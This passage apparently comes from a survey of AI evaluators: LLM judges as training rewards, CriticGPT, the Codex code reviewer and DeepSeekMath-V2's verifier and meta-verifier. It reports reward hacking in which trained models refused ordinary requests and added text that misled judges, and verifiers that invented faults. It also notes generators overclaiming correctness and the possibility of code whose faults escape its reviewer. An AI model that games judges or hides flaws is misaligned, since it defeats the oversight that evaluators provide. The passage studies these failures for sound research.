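Developers who have human labels could also use them to estimate the win rate directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge is worth adding. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even in the most favorable case, where judged comparisons are unlimited and the two models are evenly matched. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an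 easier benchmark.

The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labeled comparisons and the new ones. This is doubtful when the models being compared change. In the MT-Bench study, agreement with people varied from 70% to nearly 100% across pairs of models, and a new model that uses more markdown would probably raise the error rate of a judge biased toward markdown. Developers would therefore need new labels for each model they evaluate. Because the formula corrects only the average, it doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, so it can't correct the rewards for individual answers in a training run.

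### Judges as training rewards

For tasks without a checker, the reward in reinforcement learning often comes from a judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to models trained this way. They used a strong open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge that scores answers from 0 to 9, and trained much smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of the small judges gave a score directly, while others reasoned in writing first. Most of the reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the reference judge's.

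Three small chat models were then trained against these judges, and the reference judge scored their responses to 1,000 new requests. Agreement in the table is corrected for chance, and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with reference judge | Reference scores of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Direct score, 14B | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| Direct score with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
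| Reasoning without imitation, 8B | 86.0 | Fell by the end |
| Reasoning with imitation, 4B | 85.9 | Rose throughout |
| Reasoning with imitation, 8B | 89.3 | Rose throughout |

The chat models ended up with nearly perfect scores from whichever judge in the table they trained against. In the first three rows, the reference scores fell, which shows that the models were reward hacking. Larger direct-score judges delayed the reward hacking but did not prevent it. A judge's agreement on a fixed test did not predict these results. The 4B reasoning judge had the lowest agreement in the table, yet it was one of only two that seemed to work.

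But the high reference scores in the last two rows didn't come from better answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the 4B reasoning judge. They found that the model was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that misled the judge about the rules and the quality of the response. The reference judge kept giving these outputs high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against the trick.

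The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is the judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which it compares each answer with a baseline model's. The Llama model scored 89.6% on the benchmark's creative-writing questions, ahead of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. This showed that two strong judges had a similar weakness, although a good result with a different judge, format and set of questions would normally be strong evidence of real improvement.

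Imitation probably explains why the reference judge caught the problem in some cases but not others. A small judge that has learned to reason like the reference judge is likely to make the same errors, so the reference judge would miss outputs that exploit them. The other small judges had different faults, which the reference judge could detect. If this is right, developers should not check a training run with the model used to train its judge.

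Liu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with pairwise judges. They rewarded each answer according to the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. Each group of eight answers made 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long. When all eight answers are bad, a checker provides no training signal, but a pairwise judge still picks winners, so training reinforces the least bad answer or the most misleading one. The model trained with the reasoning judge again misled the judge, and scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard-V2's hard questions, almost level with OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

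These results make other benchmark gains harder to interpret. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that reference answers from frontier models make weaker judges considerably more accurate, and that a Llama model trained with such judges scored 73.1% on AlpacaEval and 58.7% on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks also use language-model judges, which may share a weakness with the judges used in training, and someone would have to read the answers to rule that out.

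### Preference as a standard

An LLM judge is useful for oversight mainly where nobody can check correctness, because it can approximate human preferences on far more answers than people could read. But even a judge that matched human preferences perfectly would share their limits. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small LLaMA model on about 3,000 conversations, it learned a style that GPT-4 rated highly but gained little knowledge. Its MT-Bench score from GPT-4 rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

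The MT-Bench prompt also asks for a single verdict covering all its criteria, so an answer with a factual error can win by being more detailed. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their study largely neglects safety, including honesty and harmlessness.

LLM judges can influence the human preferences they are supposed to approximate. When labelers disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgment. The labelers found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. It could equally mean that GPT-4 is persuasive, since the study had no independent record of which answer was better. If developers trained the next judge on these changed votes, its agreement with people would rise whether or not the votes had improved.

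## CriticGPT and the Codex reviewer, which write criticism for people

In the MT-Bench study, labelers who read GPT-4's reasons for a verdict were often willing to change their own vote. OpenAI deliberately used this influence in CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and announced in June 2024, which critiques ChatGPT's code for the people who rate it. The raters were paid contractors, and their ratings were used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the generator against a reward model of people's preferences. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF can work only as well as people can evaluate a model's output, and that even experts would soon be unable to do this reliably. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of bug, training may reward code that contains it.

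### Comments attached to quotes

CriticGPT takes a question and an answer and writes a critique, usually made up of several comments that each follow a passage quoted from the answer. In the paper's main example, the question is a request for a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes this line and comments that the check is insecure, because users could get around it with symlinks (entries that point to files elsewhere) or a similarly named directory. For instance, a file in "/safedir-old" would pass. A developer can confirm the fault in a minute by trying such a path. CriticGPT also suggests a safer function.

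Other comments in the same critique are weaker. One objects that the function opens files only for reading. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstates how serious these other issues are. In an example about encryption, they say that at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a bug that doesn't exist, which they call a hallucinated bug. They call a small, unhelpful complaint a nitpick.

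### Inserted bugs as a standard for free text

To train a critic by reinforcement learning, somebody has to say which critiques are good. McAleese and colleagues give four reasons why people can't do this well by comparing critiques of ordinary ChatGPT answers:

- Style affects people's preferences, so a well-written critique may get more credit than it deserves.
- A critique may make an obscure claim that the rater can't check.
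- The rater may not notice a serious bug that a critique has missed.
- Many answers contain no serious bug, so their critiques have little to teach.

OpenAI therefore had contractors break the code first. The full procedure was:

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT answer to insert subtle bugs, and describes each one as if they had caught it in a code review.
2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the altered code three times and checks that it misses each bug at least once.
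3. The same contractor rates four critiques of the altered code. Three come from models, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own bug descriptions.
4. A reward model learns to predict how the contractors ranked the critiques overall.
5. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

Raters score each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it points out the inserted bug, whether it misses any clear and severe problem, whether it contains a nitpick or a fake problem, how concise it is, and how good it is compared with the others.

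The inserted bug gives one of these questions a known answer. A contractor who has just changed a "<" to "<=" only needs to look for a comment about it, instead of reviewing the program from scratch. Whitehouse and colleagues later did something similar for judges by distorting chat requests to produce answers that should lose.

Two contractors agreed more often about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about its other qualities. They also agreed more often about which critique was better overall when they had a description of the bug. Critics trained without any inserted bugs did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs, probably because the raters' disagreements had made the reward model worse. However, GPT-4 replaced the human raters in this comparison, so the result depends on how accurately GPT-4 judges critiques.

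The second step, in which contractors tested their bugs against a critic, made the bugs noticeably subtler, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce it. OpenAI also updated the critic twice during data collection, so contractors had to fool stronger models. This resembles the selection of convincing wrong answers for PRM800K.

Inserted bugs are also an imperfect standard for judging critiques. The contractor still has to judge every other claim in a critique, and contractors tended to rate their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did. The inserted bugs were also more severe on average than the bugs models produce, and harder for people to find. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that people rarely inserted. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs instead, which might produce mistakes closer to a model's own.

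### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critique with ten comments is more likely than one with two to mention the real bug, but it is also more likely to include a false claim. Throughout the project, McAleese and colleagues found that models that hallucinated more bugs also caught more real ones.

Their search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, lets them choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. It first inserts the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the critic to pick a passage and comment on it. The critic writes four versions, and the reward model keeps the best two. The procedure then forces another quotation in each of these and samples four continuations of each. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

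reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two quoted passages and a reward model score of 1.0, and another has five and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one does. An additional comment raises the total if it lowers the reward model's score by less than the modifier. The method therefore depends on how well the reward model detects false claims and nitpicks.

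Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT cautious. Its claims were more often true, but on natural bugs it could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT prompted to write a critique. The search made it more thorough again. For most results, the team used a setting that produced four quoted passages on average. They didn't know which setting would be best for RLHF, because collecting separate training data at each one was too expensive.

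### What the critiques caught

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on inserted bugs and on natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers. The natural bugs were easier for people to find, which is unsurprising because a labeler had already caught each one.

Contractors from the same pool also wrote critiques without help, for comparison. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each answer. They could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs, and raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time. The main reason seems to be that the contractors made fewer comments. Some also didn't know the relevant Python libraries, and some of the bugs were hard. McAleese and colleagues think better human reviewers could surely beat these models,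 so the result applies to the people who were rating ChatGPT's code at the time, not to expert programmers.

CriticGPT's lead on natural bugs was smaller. The paper's abstract says raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), says they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. Both statements are correct, because the paper's results for the two comparisons round to the same number.

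| Comparison on natural bugs | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |

The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. At 95%, the interval for the first figure would run from about 58% to 67%, and for the second from about 57% to 69%. The third figure is the source of OpenAI's statement that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time", and it measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, not how many more bugs people found.

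Contractors who had help started from a critique written by CriticGPT. They often kept or deleted its comments, and less often reworded them or added their own. The results reflect that they mainly filtered its comments. These teams of contractors and CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. Their critiques had fewer hallucinations and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people working alone. At the same rate of hallucinations and nitpicks, the teams' critiques were more thorough than CriticGPT's at any search setting.

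The team also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers weren't code, so CriticGPT had not been trained for them. When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer along with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor found that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

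These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it had reported one in half of all the answers, the confirmed problems would amount to 12% of the whole set. Some of the difference could also come from critiques that persuaded raters of faults that weren't serious. Still, the result suggests that a critic could be used to pick out the answers that most need a second look. Raters found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones when they started with the critiques that the reward model scored highest.

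McAleese and colleagues also trained verifiers to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest verifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. A critic can therefore find a fault that a verifier misses, even when both are language models trained by the same team. (The idea of comparing the two came from Saunders and colleagues, whose 2022 critique-writing models were CriticGPT's closest predecessor.)

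### From better critiques to better models

OpenAI wanted better critiques because it expected them to improve ratings, which would then improve ChatGPT. It didn't test the second effect. A proper test would require training one model on ratings made with CriticGPT's help and another on ratings made without it, then comparing the code they write. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would produce a better model.

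The CriticGPT paper gives a reason the assumption could be wrong. A critic may correct some human biases but add new ones, and consistent biases in the ratings could make RLHF less effective. Suppose CriticGPT regularly objects to a harmless way of naming variables, and busy contractors accept the objection. The same mistake would then appear in thousands of ratings, much like the repeated answer-key errors that Zhu and Kang found harmful. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labeling mistakes after seeing hallucinated bugs.

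One experiment did test whether critiques help people choose the correct solution, and it found no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct one and couldn't run the code. McAleese and colleagues suspect the critic was outmatched, because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get solutions to such hard problems but didn't spend comparable computation on the critiques. They also used an early critic without the search procedure. Still, the result deserves more weight than its placement in an appendix suggests, because choosing between two answers is much closer to what raters do in RLHF than writing a critique is.

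CriticGPT was also limited to short answers. It couldn't look at other files, and the team didn't study bugs spread across many lines of a program. When OpenAI announced CriticGPT, it said it was starting to build similar models into its rating process.

### Reviewing whole repositories

OpenAI's next critic for code works on much larger programs. Codex, its coding agent, can review pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared body of code (a repository) and discuss before merging. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that CriticGPT shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical use. Maja Trębacz had also worked on CriticGPT and proposed its search procedure.

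Most earlier review tools gave the model only the diff, a list of the lines that a change adds or removes, perhaps with a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but a change's worst effects may be in files the change doesn't touch. If someone changes a function to return seconds instead of minutes, the diff can look reasonable while every other file that uses the function gets values 60 times too large.

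The Codex reviewer can read the whole repository and run code. When Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 these abilities, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training the model specifically for code review improved it further. To measure this, they had people assess reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects.

Those assessments may be less reliable than they sound. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment on code they don't maintain is correct. More than once, she thought a Codex comment on her own code was wrong and discovered only after an hour's work that it was right. This is one reason OpenAI relies on how developers respond to the reviewer in everyday use, as well as on fixed tests.

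### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI put precision before recall when it deployed the reviewer. Developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms, and then it catches nothing at all. Trębacz and colleagues accepted slightly lower recall in return for comments that people would trust. They want each comment to have a high value on this formula, given here in words:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

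As an invented example, suppose that catching a certain bug saves 60 minutes, checking the comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20 through unnecessary changes and lost trust. If the reviewer's confidence is 90%, the comment saves an expected 54 − 10 − 2 = 42 minutes. At 30%, the result is 18 − 10 − 14 = −6 minutes, so the comment should be left out. The break-even confidence is 37.5%.

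A correct review comment can also have negative value. If fixing a typo saves 5 minutes and checking the review comment takes 10, the developer loses 5 minutes even when the reviewer is certain. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

The formula doesn't always favor precision, though. If a security hole would take 6,000 minutes to deal with later, a comment that is only 1% likely to be right is still worth 60 − 10 − 19.8, or about 30 minutes. A reviewer that reported only what it was confident about would be a poor choice for code where rare mistakes are disastrous. This is why developers can instruct the reviewer to report anything from only the most certain and critical issues to as many as possible. In practice, the numbers in the formula are guesses. The reviewer's confidence may be wrong, and Trębacz's hour of checking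 shows that the second term can be much larger than expected.

Teams can put such instructions in a file called AGENTS.md, stored with the code. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, describes an example from Codex's own repository, where one program sends a notification named "rawResponseItem/completed". Renaming it would look like harmless cleanup and the code would still compile, but another OpenAI product that listens for the old name would stop receiving the notification. A short rule tells the reviewer to look out for changes like this.

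In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer made 98% of the required comments with such rules and 58.3% without them. The tests consisted of known rule violations and safe changes that resembled them, so 98% isn't the share of all bugs that the reviewer finds. Srikanth also found that broad rules easily led to unnecessary comments, and recommends a few narrow ones.

### Opposite settings for training and for people

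A reward model used to train Codex and a reviewer that comments on its code both look for mistakes in programs, but Trębacz and colleagues argue against using the same evaluator for both because the two jobs call for opposite settings.

| | Reward model in training | Reviewer for people |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Catch as many mistakes as possible | Avoid false alarms |
| Information about the task | Can include extra details, such as exactly what the code must do | Often incomplete, so the reviewer has to infer what the developer wants |
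| Code it sees | Written by the model in training | Written by people, models or both, in many languages and styles |
| Cost of too many objections | Acceptable | Developers lose trust and stop reading |

Training evaluators and deployed reviewers differ in how much information they have, which matters as much as how strict they are. An evaluator can hold the generator to precise instructions during training because the evaluator has those instructions. A deployed reviewer knows less about what the developer intended, so if it were equally strict, it would often object to things the developer had done on purpose.

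Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one evaluator for both jobs could make it fail at both. A generator trained heavily against it may learn habits that satisfy the evaluator but annoy people, such as writing overly cautious or stylised code. For instance, if the evaluator flags any program that might crash, the generator could learn to wrap every line in error handling. The same evaluator would then not flag the excess error handling when reviewing the code for a developer, who would have to read all of it.

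Arunkumar and colleagues partly support the advice to let reward models object too much. They recommend strict verifiers over lenient ones, although their strict verifiers could also do damage. Trębacz and colleagues' argument is reasonable but untested, because they report no experiment comparing one shared evaluator with two separate ones.

OpenAI made reviewing for people a separate task in Codex's training and kept checking how well the reviewer grades Codex's own code. The reviewer and the generator are the same underlying model doing different tasks, so they may have the same blind spots.

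CriticGPT belongs partly in each column of the table. A person read its critiques, so false alarms wasted time and could mislead. But the person's rating then went into training, where a missed bug could be rewarded repeatedly. This helps explain why McAleese and colleagues couldn't say what the right balance between false alarms and missed bugs was.

### How often developers act on the comments

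The Codex reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud version. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Within OpenAI, where it reviews every pull request, 52.7% of its comments lead to a code change. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company, and over 80% of the reactions developers left on its comments were positive.

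These figures show that the comments are often useful, but they don't measure precision exactly. An author may ignore a correct comment because the problem isn't worth fixing, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing. The figures are an even weaker measure of recall, because a bug the reviewer misses produces no comment.

This gap matters for one of the safety claims in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Because the same model writes and reviews the code, Codex could learn to write code with faults its reviewer doesn't detect. Trębacz and colleagues look for signs of this by comparing how often the reviewer finds useful issues in Codex's code and in people's code. They consider it similarly effective on both and conclude that oversight isn't being meaningfully weakened. But a lower rate for Codex's code could mean either better code or better-hidden mistakes,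 and the reviewer could be missing a growing number of serious bugs even if the rate stayed the same.

They also tested the reviewer on issues that people had already confirmed, while limiting its computation. It found a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation that Codex had used to write the code. This supports their view that checking code can take less computation than writing it, since one well-chosen test may be enough to show that a program is wrong. However, the reviewer found fewer of the known issues in Codex's code than in people's code, and its recall dropped faster on Codex's code as they reduced the computation. The issues had also come from an earlier version of the reviewer, so the test left out any that both versions would miss.

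*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, an outside study by Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), examined how developers respond to AI reviewers on the code-hosting site GitHub, using 54,713 comments from Python projects. Developers marked 54.8% of the Codex reviewer's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor's and 72.9% for GitHub Copilot's. These differences may be due more to the type of comment than to accuracy. About 89% of Codex's resolved comments were about functional defects, while many of Copilot's were about documentation or alternative ways to write the code. Codex's rate isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's own figures, though it looks close to them, because developers can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

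An unresolved comment isn't necessarily wrong either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 112, the code was intentional, and in 67, the comment was incorrect. These proportions may not hold for other comments, since developers replied to only about 7% of the unresolved ones.

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, compared AI and human reviewers across 300 projects. Projects adopted 56.5% of the code changes suggested by people but only 16.6% of those suggested by AI reviewers. The study covers many AI reviewers and doesn't report a separate result for Codex. It counts a suggestion as adopted only if the suggested code ended up in the project, which is a stricter standard than a resolved comment. Adopted AI suggestions were followed by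 larger increases in code size and complexity than adopted human suggestions.

Recall can be measured only on code whose bugs are already known. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) collected 584 pull requests, each with a known defect that a reviewer could have spotted. It tested eight review agents with four underlying models, and the best systems found only about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product, found 8.1%.

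In *OpenCodeReview*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared their own reviewer with Codex and Claude Code on 200 pull requests for which experts had verified a list of comments. Their reviewer did best with all six underlying models, but its highest F1 score was only 25.1%. Claude Code scored 11.6% with the same model. Li and colleagues attribute part of their reviewer's lead to a second check that removes comments the diff contradicts.

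### What happens when people trust the reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, because a team could treat a review without comments as proof that a change is safe. In her talk, Trębacz said people were already starting to do this. OpenAI watches for it by tracking how many merged changes need bug fixes later. Trębacz and colleagues report that such cases have become less common, but give no figures.

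A clean review may be only weak evidence that a pull request has no defects. Suppose that 30% of pull requests contain a defect, and that the reviewer catches a third of them, as the best systems in *CR-Bench-v2* do, and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 pull requests, 10 get a comment and 90 get a clean review. Of those 90, 20 still contain a defect, or about 22%. A clean review therefore lowers the risk of a defect from 30% to 22%, which is useful but doesn't justify skipping other checks.

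Comments can also mislead people by drawing their attention away from the rest of the code. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers, some of whom started from a review written by ChatGPT. Those developers kept 89% of the issues it raised and concentrated on the code it pointed to, while developers without its help commented on a much wider range of places. The developers with the AI review didn't find a larger number of serious problems than those who worked alone. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which cites what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the AI reviews led people to find additional minor problems but didn't save them time or make them more confident.

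The contractors who worked with CriticGPT did write more thorough critiques than those who worked alone, so the effect of a critic's help evidently depends on the critic and the task. But they too were more likely to keep or delete CriticGPT's comments than to add their own. If a critic misses a serious bug, people who start from its critique may be less likely to look for that bug.

The pressure to rely on AI reviewers is growing along with the amount of code. Srikanth reports that the weekly number of pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026, but still describes Codex as "an additional reviewer" alongside tests and required approvals. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that relies on AI reviewers more heavily. Its internal product has about a million lines of code, all written by Codex. People may review the pull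 requests but don't have to, and agents now do almost all of the reviewing. Codex revises each change until the agent reviewers accept it, and often merges it itself. The reviewers' comments therefore go mainly to another model, and a person may never read them.

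## DeepSeekMath-V2, a verifier that must justify its score

When a model revises its work in response to another model's critique, a false objection can lead it to change something that was right. The critic's training therefore has to reward true criticism, which is hard to do if the training data contain only scores. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek encountered this problem while training a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language.

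Final-answer rewards are of little use for proofs, since many theorems have no numerical answer to check against an answer key. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to read whole proofs. Shao and colleagues call it a verifier, but it writes a critique as well as giving a score, so it is both a critic and a verifier.

### Right score, invented fault

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It discusses the main steps, describes any faults and then gives one of three scores:

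- 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous
- 0.5 if the logic is sound overall but there are minor errors or omitted details
- 0 if there are fatal errors or serious gaps

To get training data, DeepSeek collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write and repeatedly revise proofs. Mathematicians scored a random sample of these. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verifier for matching their scores:

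score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s′ is the verifier's score and s is the expert's. An exact match earns 1, a score one level off earns 0.5, and confusing a perfect proof with a worthless one earns 0. With only three levels, a verifier can do fairly well without reading the proofs. If the experts' scores are evenly split among the three levels, giving every proof 0.5 earns an average of 0.67.

The formula also doesn't account for what the critique says. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity without showing that it isn't zero, and an expert gives it 0.5 for the omission. The verifier also gives it 0.5, but for an algebra mistake that doesn't exist. The reward is 1 − |0.5 − 0.5| = 1, the maximum, so training reinforces the invented mistake along with the score. Shao and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability. CriticGPT's critiques also contained invented bugs, but a person rated what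 those critiques said.

In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) saw a more extreme result of rewarding only the verdict. Their verifiers called each proof right or wrong, so even random guesses earned a reward half the time. Some rewarded outputs repeated phrases or gave a verdict with almost no argument. Training made such outputs more common, and the runs that collapsed often degraded severely within the next 5 to 10 updates. The team added a second language model that cancels the reward for garbled text. It doesn't check the mathematics, so a fluent account of an invented fault would still pass.

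### Checking the criticism

DeepSeek's remedy was a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, then checks whether the reported faults are real and justify the score. Experts graded a set of analyses to train it. An analysis gets 0 if all the faults it reports are unfounded. It gets 0.5 if only some are unfounded, or if the faults are real but the score doesn't fit them or the wording is inaccurate. Otherwise it gets 1.

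The verifier's new reward is the score reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade. The table applies this formula to the proof with the missing check, whose correct score is 0.5.

| Verifier's analysis | Score given | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the missing check | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the missing check and an invented mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
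| Reports only an invented mistake | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reports no faults | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the old reward, inventing a mistake earned twice as much as finding nothing. Under the new one, it earns nothing.

In the last row, the meta-verifier gives full marks to an analysis that missed the fault because its instructions require it to treat an analysis that reports no faults as reasonable, even when the proof contains obvious errors. Meta-verification therefore discourages invented faults, and only the score reward discourages missed ones. But if a proof has two fatal errors, a verifier that reports one of them and gives a score of 0 earns the full reward, so it has no incentive to find the other.

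The meta-verifier also has the verifier's original weakness. It explains its grade in writing, but its training rewards only how close the grade is to the expert's. It could learn to give the right grade for bad reasons, and no third model checks for this. But Shao and colleagues argue that its job is easier than the verifier's, since checking a fault that somebody has already pointed out takes less work than finding one.

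### How much the critiques improved

With the new reward, the average quality of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores remained equally accurate. The first verifier had therefore scored proofs just as accurately with worse analyses, which is good evidence that training a verifier to give accurate scores doesn't train it to write good critiques.

The meta-verifier produced the scores that rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier had been trained to raise them. The verifier may have stopped reporting faults that don't exist, or it may partly have learned what kinds of analyses the meta-verifier scores highly. New expert grades for both sets of analyses would better distinguish these explanations.

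Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked other models more independently in *AdvancedMathBench*. Experts with PhD-level training annotated 888 model-written proofs, locating any errors. Eleven models then assessed the proofs, and another language model compared their analyses with the experts' annotations. This comparison is fairly easy because the language model is given the expert's analysis, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time. The table shows how often four of the eleven models correctly rejected a flawed proof, first counting only the verdict and then also requiring sound reasons.

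| Model | Right verdict | Right verdict and sound reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average drop across all eleven models was 12.3 percentage points. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections had wrong or incomplete reasons.

Kong and colleagues also trained two versions of their own verifier, one rewarded only for its verdict and one whose reward also depended on its reasons. The first rejected 67.3% of flawed proofs. The second rejected 72.1% and accepted slightly more of the valid proofs. Unlike at DeepSeek, rewarding better reasons also improved the verdicts, but the test had only 94 proofs.

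The opposite mismatch also occurs, when a verdict is counted as wrong even though the criticism is true. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, read the objections that models had raised to proofs labeled correct in a benchmark. Of 20 objections from GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the human annotators had missed, nine were about minor errors, and two were nonsense. Of 20 from the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. If those labels supplied the rewards, training would penalise a strong verifier for finding errors that the annotators had missed.

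### Paying the generator to admit faults

DeepSeek used the finished verifier to train the proof generator. At first the reward was simply the verifier's score for the proof. But when the generator had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier could easily find flaws. DeepSeek therefore added a reward for the self-assessment:

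reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment score is calculated like the verifier's reward. It is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's score, multiplied by a grade for the quality of the analysis. The table assumes that the verifier scores each proof correctly and that any faults the generator reports in a wrong proof are real.

| Proof | Self-assessment | Calculation | Reward |
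|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Marked wrong | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Claimed correct | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Recognised as correct | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |
| Correct | Marked wrong | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |

When a proof is flawed, the generator gets more reward for admitting it than for claiming the proof is correct, but any correct proof gets at least three times as much reward as an honestly reported failure. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing errors before it finishes, rather than just reporting them.

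The reward doesn't train the generator to claim success only when it is nearly certain, though, because claiming success has the higher expected reward whenever success is more likely than not. For example, if the generator estimates that a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and a 40% chance of being worthless, claiming that the proof is correct gives an expected self-assessment reward of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144, while marking it wrong gives at most 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096.

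"Honest" here also means agreeing with the verifier, so a generator loses reward for reporting a fault that the verifier misses. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof a score of 1, a generator that also misses the error earns the full reward of 1, while one that notices it and marks its proof wrong earns only 0.76.

### Labels without people

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to find them. DeepSeek first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review, then automated the labeling:

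1. The verifier writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each analysis that reports a fault several times. The analysis counts as valid if most of these assessments confirm it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, that score becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the label is 1.
5. In all other cases, DeepSeek discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

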